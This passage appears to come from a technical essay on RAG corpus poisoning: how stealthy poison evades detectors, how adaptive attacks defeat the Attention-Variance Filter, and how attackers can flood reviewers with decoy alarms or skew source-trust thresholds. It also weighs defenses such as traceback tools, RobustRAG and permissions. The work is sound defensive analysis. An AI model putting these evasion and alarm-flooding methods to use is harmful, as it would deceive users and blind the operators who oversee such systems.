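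Odd wording and suspicious embeddings, by contrast, are side effects of how the attacker wrote the poison, so the attacker can remove them and keep the attack. TriShieldRAG's intake check failed for this reason.

To define what it would mean for poison to stay hidden, Choudhary and colleagues use the test described earlier, in which a defender has to pick the poisoned one of two retrieved sets. The defender's advantage is

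Adv = |Pr(defender wins) − ½|,

so it is zero for a defender who can only guess and ½ for one who is always right. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage greater than τ. Perfect stealth means τ = 0. The attention-based detector's average score of 0.78 corresponds to an advantage of 0.28, so existing attacks are far from perfectly stealthy.

The researchers who developed the Attention-Variance Filter also tried to defeat it. Their adaptive attacker had full access to the language model, the question and the other retrieved passages, and tailored each poisoned passage to a single question. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and attack method, the attack succeeded 10% to 35% of the time, averaging 22%. The average time per question ranged from 1.7 to 5.2 hours, about a thousand times as long as an ordinary PoisonedRAG attack. The slowest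 combination took 4.3 days on one high-end graphics processor for 20 questions.

The filter clearly made the attacker's job harder, but attacks could succeed more often than the highest observed rate of 35%. Each combination was tested on only 20 questions, so that rate represents seven successes and is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 59%. An attacker with a better method or more computing power might also do better.

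Choudhary and colleagues also state that the filter kept adaptive attacks below the success rate of attacks on an undefended system, but their figures don't establish this. With the Mistral-7B model and Natural Questions, the best adaptive attack succeeded on 35% of its 20 questions, while the ordinary attack succeeded on only 9.2% of 100 questions with no defense. Comparing the two rates directly is biased against the filter, because the 20 questions came disproportionately from cases in which an ordinary attack had already worked. For the same reason, these figures don't show how much of the filter's protection survives an adaptive attack.

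The adaptive attack takes about a thousand times as much computing time as the ordinary attack, but the ordinary attack takes very little. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for a suitable processor, the adaptive attack costs about $5 to $16 per question. That might stop someone who wants to plant thousands of falsehoods, but not someone who wants to change one answer about a company's solvency or a drug's safety.

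Access is the more serious obstacle, because the attacker needs to know which clean passages the system will retrieve. The poison may stop working if those passages change. An outsider usually can't find this out when the system searches a company's private files. If the system combines Wikipedia with publicly available models, though, an attacker could build a copy and test the poison there.

### Where the argument stops working

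The argument requires most of the retrieved passages to be clean, because poisoned passages that form a majority don't each need unusual influence. Choudhary and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because getting many passages into the top results takes too many resources. That is plausible for a web search engine, where an attacker would have to rank several pages above established sites, but much less so for a corpus with few documents on the subject. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, five easily produced passages were usually enough to fill a retrieved set of five.

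The TriShieldRAG test with zero to five poisoned passages shows how much an attacker gains by planting more passages than the argument covers. With one poisoned passage among five, the attack succeeded 13% of the time, including two percentage points of errors the system made without any poison. With three, it succeeded 60% of the time. An attacker who expects a monitor to look for concentrated influence can therefore plant more passages, which makes the attack more effective and spreads its influence.

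But planting more passages leaves more documents for an intake check to find, and filters such as RAGDefender and TrustRAG look for near-copies. An operator who combined such a filter with an influence monitor would force the attacker to avoid both patterns. The combination might still fail against an attacker who adapts to both at once, and TriShieldRAG is a reason not to assume it would work.

The argument also requires the clean passages to agree on the right answer, with at least two supporting it, because the filter may remove a clean passage if it is the only one that contains the answer. Such passages are common for recent events, obscure subjects and internal documents that state a fact only once. Many false claims about these subjects would not contradict any consensus among clean passages. Even a perfect measure of influence could not then distinguish a poisoned passage from a clean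 one that is the only source of the answer.

A poisoned passage must influence the answer to succeed, but the filter measures influence only indirectly, through attention weights. Choudhary and colleagues describe these weights as a convenient proxy, not a measure of cause and effect. Their adaptive attacks partly succeeded because some poisoned passages kept their influence while drawing less conspicuous attention. A better measure of influence might catch such passages, or attackers might adapt to that measure too.

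The final limit is computational. Choudhary and colleagues call the tradeoff between effectiveness and stealth fundamental, but they concede that a trace can exist without any practical way to find it. Similarly, an encrypted message contains its text, but an eavesdropper can't extract it in any reasonable time. Nobody has shown whether poison can be hidden this way. Their argument is a good reason to study influence, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate and is little help with false alarms.

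### Alarms that the attacker wants

An attacker can also use a detector against its operator by setting it off on purpose. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called this "squealing" in intrusion detection. They tested it on Snort, a widely used program that looks for known attack patterns, and wrote that the attack could easily be generalized to any intrusion detector.

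In a RAG system, the attacker would add documents that look suspicious but contain nothing false. The hypothetical monitor described earlier screens 1,000 new documents a day, one of them poisoned, and raises one real alarm and ten false ones. Suppose an attacker added 200 harmless documents that the monitor flagged. The monitor's error rate on everyone else's documents would stay the same, but the day's false alarms would rise to about 210, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from 9% to 0.5%. At five minutes per alarm, the day's review would grow from 55 minutes to more than 17 hours.

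An attacker who knows the detector could flood reviewers with harmless documents written to trigger it, which would help hide a poisoned document among them. The extra alarms could also lead the operator to raise the threshold until reviewers could handle the workload, which would let more poisoned documents through from then on. Published false-positive rates don't predict this risk, because they are measured on clean documents that nobody wrote to trigger the detector.

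The operator has some protection, since a sudden rise in alarms is a sign that something is wrong. If all 200 documents came from one account, a reviewer could deal with them together, but this requires knowing who submitted each document. Kumar and Sahaym assume that some outside system verifies identities and prevents one person from posing as many. A company can usually do that for its employees, but an operator that indexes the open web can't, because anyone can register more domain names.

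An attacker could also try to get other people's documents blocked. Kumar and Sahaym list this as a separate goal, together with making honest sources appear untrustworthy. This attack is most dangerous where a filter deletes flagged documents without review, because a false alarm then removes evidence from the answer. For example, an attacker could make a competitor's accurate safety notice disappear from a chatbot's answers without changing the notice.

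Systems that learn from reviewers' decisions can make such damage last. The system that Kumar and Sahaym built adjusts its threshold to each source's record. It blocks a document when the estimated probability of poison reaches

τ = 1 / (1 + ρκ),

where ρ is how many times worse it is to miss a poisoned document than to block a clean one. The multiplier κ is 1 for a new source. It can fall to 0.25 as reviewers clear the source's documents and rise to 20 as they confirm poison.

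If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful block, a new source's documents are blocked when their estimated probability of being poisoned reaches 1/6, or about 17%. The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, for the least trusted source and 1/2.25, or about 44%, for the most trusted. An attacker who got reviewers to confirm enough false alarms about an honest publisher could push that publisher's threshold toward 1%. An attacker could also move their own source's threshold toward 44% by patiently submitting accurate documents before planting anything false. The limits on κ restrict how far either kind of manipulation can move a threshold.

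Kumar and Sahaym examined corrupted review records only in a simulation, and their main results assume every record is correct. They also assume the clean sample used to set the threshold contains nothing from the attacker. The perplexity filter's threshold was roughly the second-highest score in its sample, so a few documents planted in that sample could raise it substantially. An operator who regularly resets the threshold from recent documents, to keep up with changes in the corpus, would give an attacker a new chance to do this each time.

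## What reduces the number of false alarms, and at what cost?

An operator facing 1,000 false alarms a day can reduce that number without a better detector by changing what the detector inspects, when anyone looks, which flags reach a person, or what the system does with suspect text. Each change has a drawback, and several don't help catch poison the detector misses.

| What the operator changes | Example | Main cost | Still helps if poison evades the detector? |
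|---|---|---|---|
| Material inspected | Check only outside uploads | Poison elsewhere goes unchecked | No |
| Reason for inspecting | Trace passages after a complaint | The harm comes first | Yes, if someone complains |
| Flags that reach a person | Second check, waiting, grouping | Missed poison, delay | No |
| Response to a flag | Delete the passage silently | Worse answers to clean questions | No |
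| Way of answering | Answer from each passage separately | More computing, lost accuracy | Yes, while poison is a small minority |
| Access to the corpus and results | Write permissions, combined search | Fewer sources, more administration | Yes |

### Checking where poison is likelier

Suppose an operator inspects a share s of the material, and that share contains a share c of the poison. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the ratio of real to false alarms is multiplied by about c/s, and the overall detection rate is multiplied by c. Picking items at random doesn't improve the ratio, because c then equals s.

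The intake monitor screens 1,000 new documents a day, one of them poisoned, and 9% of its alarms are real. If 200 of the documents come from outside the organization and include all the poison, checking only those 200 would cut false alarms from ten a day to two and raise the share of alarms that are real to 33%. If insiders instead plant a fifth of the poison, the overall detection rate drops from 98% to 78%. Outside documents may also be more varied and therefore harder to judge. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the 200 documents would produce six false alarms a day, and 14% of alarms would be real.

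Checking only new or changed text also reduces false alarms. A full scan of the 2.7 million stored passages in the earlier example produces about 26,800 false alarms, while checking 1,000 changed passages a day produces ten a day. But these checks miss poison that entered the corpus before monitoring began, so the operator also needs to scan everything at least once.

An operator can also check passages only when they are retrieved, since a passage that is never retrieved can't change an answer. Popular passages are then checked repeatedly. If a system gives 100,000 answers a day and uses ten passages for each, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 10,000 false flags a day. If those answers draw on only 50,000 distinct passages, a detector that uses only a passage's text can store and reuse its results, leaving reviewers about 500 flagged passages to check. Detectors that compare a passage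 with the question or with its neighbors can't reuse results.

Restricting checks to high-stakes questions, such as those about drug doses or payments, makes each real alarm more valuable. If 1,000 of the 100,000 daily answers address such questions, the monitor raises ten false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Precision improves only if attackers favor the same questions, and an attacker who learns which questions or sources the operator skips can target them.

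### Starting from a complaint

A user's complaint about a wrong answer narrows the search far more than any of these rules. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that starts from the user's question and the wrong answer they reported. It retrieves five passages and uses a language model to check whether each one makes the reported answer more likely. It removes those that do and retrieves again, until it has found five passages that don't. In tests of three attacks on three datasets, with 50 complaints for each combination, RAGForensics wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

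Several of the same researchers later built RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested on nine attacks and five datasets. It ranks passages by similarity to the question, splits the ranking into groups, and runs the RAG system on each group until enough groups no longer produce the reported answer. Every passage u in those groups then gets a responsibility score,

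RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3,

where ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question, SC is how closely their meanings match, and GC is how strongly the passage pushes a model toward the wrong answer. RAGOrigin first rescales the three measures so that they are comparable. It then sorts the scores into two clusters and labels the higher one as poison. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones. Each complaint took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

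A false-positive rate of 1% to 3% is acceptable here because poison is common among the few passages that RAGOrigin examines. The same rate would produce too many false alarms in a scan of the whole corpus. In the same tests on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter that flagged almost nothing classified about 57% of the passages correctly, which implies that about 43% were poisoned. The same reasoning puts the poisoned share at 23% for HotpotQA. At those base rates, with RAGOrigin's 1% false-positive rate against ordinary PoisonedRAG, 97% to 99% of the passages it flags are poisoned.

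All the complaints behind those figures followed successful attacks, whereas many real complaints would be about ordinary mistakes. RAGForensics tells its language model to ignore whether a passage is true, so an outdated but honest passage that caused the error would count as poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that no attack caused it. But removing an honest, outdated passage would also change the answer, so this test can distinguish corpus errors from model errors, but not attacks from honest mistakes.

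RAGOrigin's clustering always produces a higher-scoring group, so it would flag passages even when no poison exists. An operator would need a separate test to check whether there is any poison. Both tools also rely on honest user reports. If the operator deleted whatever the tools flagged, someone could report a correct answer as wrong and get the accurate passages behind it removed.

RAGCharacter, the method proposed in *Needle-in-RAG*, tries to limit the damage from a wrong deletion by letting the operator remove a sentence and keep the rest of the passage. After a complaint, it hides suspect stretches of the text behind the answer and reruns the question to see whether the wrong answer disappears. The drawback is that the operator must log the exact text behind every answer, because nobody knows in advance which answers will draw complaints.

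### Requiring more than one signal

Two detectors can raise far fewer false alarms than one if both must agree before an alarm is raised. The size of the reduction depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 answers a day, ten of them poisoned. Each detector catches 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and their misses are independent.

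| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,000 | 9.8 | 1% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 10 | 9.6 | 49% |
| Both tests, the second repeating 5% of the first's false alarms | 50 | 9.6 | 16% |
| Both tests, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 500 | 9.6 | 1.9% |

If two tests each have a 1% false-positive rate and a passage goes to reviewers only when both flag it, the combined rate is one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), provided their errors are independent. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, the combined rate is one in 200. Such overlap is likely when the tests use similar evidence. For instance, an unusual drug name can raise a passage's perplexity and also lower the word probabilities that GMTP measures.

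The TRACE detector shows how much a related second check can achieve. As described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it first looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in at least four of five retrieved passages. It then treats each such word as the answer, measures influence again, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur in at least three passages.

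TRACE's first stage can raise a false signal when honest sources agree, because the word they share may simply be the right answer. This happened for 13.1% of clean questions, and the second stage reduced it to 5.3%. Counting all causes, TRACE still raised false alarms for 13.2% of clean questions, while catching 88% of poisoned sets. A stricter setting lowered the false-positive rate to 7.7%.

TRACE did worse when at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. It raised alarms 39% of the time in that test, which used only 17 retrieved sets. Because attacks are rare, Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for initial screening.

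Requiring both tests to agree also makes evasion easier. If an attacker cuts one test's detection rate to 20%, the pair's detection rate can't exceed 20%, however good the other test is. If either test can raise an alarm alone, the attacker has to evade both, but TriShieldRAG's failure showed that this may not be hard. Reviewers would also get about 1,990 false alarms a day if the tests' errors were independent.

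Another policy is to send a passage to reviewers only after it has been flagged for two different questions. Suppose the system retrieves a clean passage for five questions, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The passage has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of at least two. Waiting doesn't help if the detector uses only the passage's text, because it then returns the same result for every question. The delay also lets poison reach at least two answers before anyone reviews it, and a passage aimed at one rarely asked question might never get a second flag.

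Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a measure that builds up evidence over many questions. Query pattern differential, or QPD, is the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions:

QPD(d) = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals).

Targeted poison should score near 1 because the system rarely retrieves it for anything other than its target. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, QPD caught 67% of the poison among Wikipedia articles but only 17% among posts from a computer security forum. Thornton reports a workload of 6.8 to 9.7 alerts a day, but these numbers are the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of documents in each corpus. They therefore count the false alarms from one full scan, and the daily number depends on how often the operator scans. A legitimate guide to resetting administrator passwords could also score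 near 1, and it would do so in every scan.

Grouping related alerts saves reviewers work without changing the detector. At the supercomputing center in Illinois, one break-in set off about 1,100 alerts, which reviewers could have handled as a single case. Reviewers of a RAG system could group alerts by passage, by claim or by the account that uploaded the text. But a reviewer might read five harmless documents from a group of 200 and clear the rest, including a poisoned one.

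### Letting software review the alarms

Software already closes some alerts in security operations centers. The triage system that Turcotte and colleagues described in 2025 learns from analysts' past decisions. Over six months it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. It needs a long record of reviewed alerts, which a new RAG monitor won't have, and it can learn the analysts' mistakes.

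A language model needs no such record. RAGForensics, which uses a language model to make each decision, is the closest thing to a tested reviewer of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues tested it for RAGOrigin, it wrongly flagged 5% of clean passages on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG's black-box attack. They also adapted SELF-RAG, a model trained to judge whether a passage supports an answer, and it wrongly flagged 85%. If those rates held for 1,000 false alarms, reviewers would still have to check 50 after RAGForensics and 850 after SELF-RAG.

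RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned passages on the two main datasets when tested against four other attacks, which make the system refuse to answer. A reviewer with those miss rates would forward about one to five of every ten real alarms. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions inside the poisoned text that misled the judging model. A language model that reads suspect passages can be manipulated in the same way as the model it protects.

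The original RAGForensics paper reported a more reassuring result. When adaptive attackers added statements meant to mislead the judge, RAGForensics still missed less than 5% of the poison. The later result comes from largely the same team. It is more credible because it counts against their own earlier tool, though it also helps the case for their new one.

Both judges assessed whether a passage supported or encouraged a particular answer, which accurate passages also do. Neither checked whether the passage was true. A language model used this way can find the sentence a human reviewer should look at, but someone still has to check the claim against an outside source.

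### Deleting suspect passages without review

If the system silently drops whatever the detector flags, reviewers have no alarms to read, but users get worse answers because the false positives remove legitimate text.

Choudhary and colleagues report that the Attention-Variance Filter lowers accuracy on clean questions by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. With passages from Google Search, the largest loss was about eight points. With Wikipedia passages, Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43% when the filter used the five most-attended words in each passage, but didn't fall when it used every word. In a few settings, accuracy rose slightly.

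A loss of five points would mean 5,000 more wrong answers in every 100,000, in a system where perhaps ten are poisoned. Newer models may lose less, since most of the tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters. But the comparison still depends heavily on the base rate b. Suppose the filter restores 50 points of accuracy on poisoned questions, which is near the best result in the tests, and costs five points on clean ones. It then reduces the total number of wrong answers only if

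50b > 5(1 − b),

which requires more than one question in 11 to be poisoned. If a wrong answer caused by poison did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the filter would be worthwhile above about one in 1,000.

To measure how much a filter harms answers, an operator has to run a sample of clean questions with and without it and compare the results, because counting alarms doesn't show this. The operator could also keep a log of deletions and review a small random sample to check whether the filter has begun removing good evidence.

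### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. It raises no alarms because it doesn't try to recognize poison. In the keyword version, as Choudhary and colleagues describe it, the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage. The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the keywords whose count exceeds the number of passages that might be poisoned. The model writes the final answer from those keywords.

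Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and assumes that at most one is poisoned. It then keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two answers. The system drops a false name that only the poisoned passage produces, because it appears in one answer. If two clean passages each produce the right name, that name stays, whatever the attacker writes. This is the basis of RobustRAG's guarantee, which holds for particular questions and a stated maximum number of poisoned passages. The guarantee doesn't depend on the poison's wording, embedding or influence, so studying a detector doesn't help an attacker.

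The guarantee fails if more passages are poisoned than the operator assumed. In this example, two poisoned passages would be enough to get the false name through, and PoisonedRAG often fills all five retrieved slots. Poisoned content can also get through when no keyword reaches the threshold, because the system then uses all the keywords, including any from the poisoned passage.

That gap matters most for questions that need several passages. To find where a company's founder was born, a model may need one passage that names the founder and another that gives the birthplace, and neither answers the question alone. Choudhary and colleagues report that on HotpotQA the separate answers were always "I don't know." A poisoned passage that states a complete false answer is then the only source of keywords. With one poisoned passage in ten, attacks on the keyword version succeeded 16% to 25% of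 the time on HotpotQA, compared with 5% to 10% on Natural Questions.

They call this a fundamental failure, but their own results on clean questions are better than that suggests. With Mistral-7B, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 59% of HotpotQA questions correctly, against 51% for an undefended system. When no passage yields a keyword, RobustRAG lets the model answer from its own knowledge. This may explain the result, because HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia. The model's own knowledge would be little help with questions about a company's private files.

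Reading ten passages separately also takes about ten times as much model computation. On other clean questions, accuracy fell by one to six points with GPT-4o and by as much as 23 points with Mistral-7B, on multiple-choice news questions. When the Attention-Variance Filter ran first, it reduced attack success to an average of 1.2% but didn't recover most of the lost accuracy. On the news questions under attack, Mistral-7B scored 58% with both defenses and 73% to 79% with the filter alone.

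### Keeping poison out of the corpus and the results

Restrictions on adding documents stop some poisoned text before it reaches a detector. An operator can let only named employees add documents, require a second person to approve outside material, or index only listed websites. These rules work however well the attacker disguises the text. An approved list did not measurably reduce the accuracy of He's system, but a system that needs recent or wide-ranging information would lose more accuracy, because much of the useful text comes from sources nobody has approved. The restrictions also don't stop an authorized insider, or an employee who uploads a poisoned report in good faith.

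Permissions don't lower the false-positive rate, and they reduce the precision of the alarms. If they kept out 90% of the poison in the intake example, the monitor would raise one real alarm every ten days and still about ten false ones every day, so precision would fall from 9% to 1%. But the operator could then run fewer checks or raise the threshold and still let less poison through than before.

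Source records, which list who added each document, when and from where, make both reviews and cleanups faster. If a reviewer confirms that one document is poisoned, the operator can suspend everything else from the same account, including documents the detector didn't flag. If the reviewer is wrong, the operator would be suspending an honest contributor's documents. The records also have to stay attached to each passage when software splits documents, or a reviewer who sees a flagged passage won't know where it came from.

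The operator can also make poison harder to retrieve. Combined search adds a keyword score to the usual embedding similarity:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score,

with both scores scaled from 0 to 1 for each question. Thornton tested it against an attack that plants a pair of documents and needs the system to retrieve both. The attacker can add documents and knows the embedding model or a close substitute. The table gives results for the security forum. Its last column counts only attacks that also stayed hidden, meaning that harmless questions retrieved the documents less than 30% of the time.

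| Attack and search method | Retrieved both documents | Retrieved both and stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
| Ordinary attack, combined search | 0% | 0% |
| Stronger attack, combined search | 100% | 20–44% |

The drop from 38% to 0% is based on 50 attacks at each of three settings of α. The stronger attack targets both kinds of score. Thornton says combined search cut this attacker's success rate from 38% to between 20% and 44%, but those figures come from different columns, which measure success differently. By the measure that gave 38%, the stronger attack succeeded every time. This may be partly because the test used a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, so the poison had fewer competitors. Thornton also didn't run the stronger attack against embedding search alone, so the results don't show whether combined search made it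 any less successful.

An attacker who fears discovery cares about staying hidden, but a false answer does harm whether or not the attack is hidden. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the system retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks with every search method. Those attacks scored zero overall only because the system also retrieved the documents for harmless questions.

The best setting is also unclear. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or lower, which gives keywords at least half the weight, but the stronger attack stayed hidden most often at those settings. It succeeded 36% of the time at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, compared with 20% at 0.7. Thornton did not measure how the settings affect the retrieval of honest documents, so an operator would have to test that before choosing a setting.
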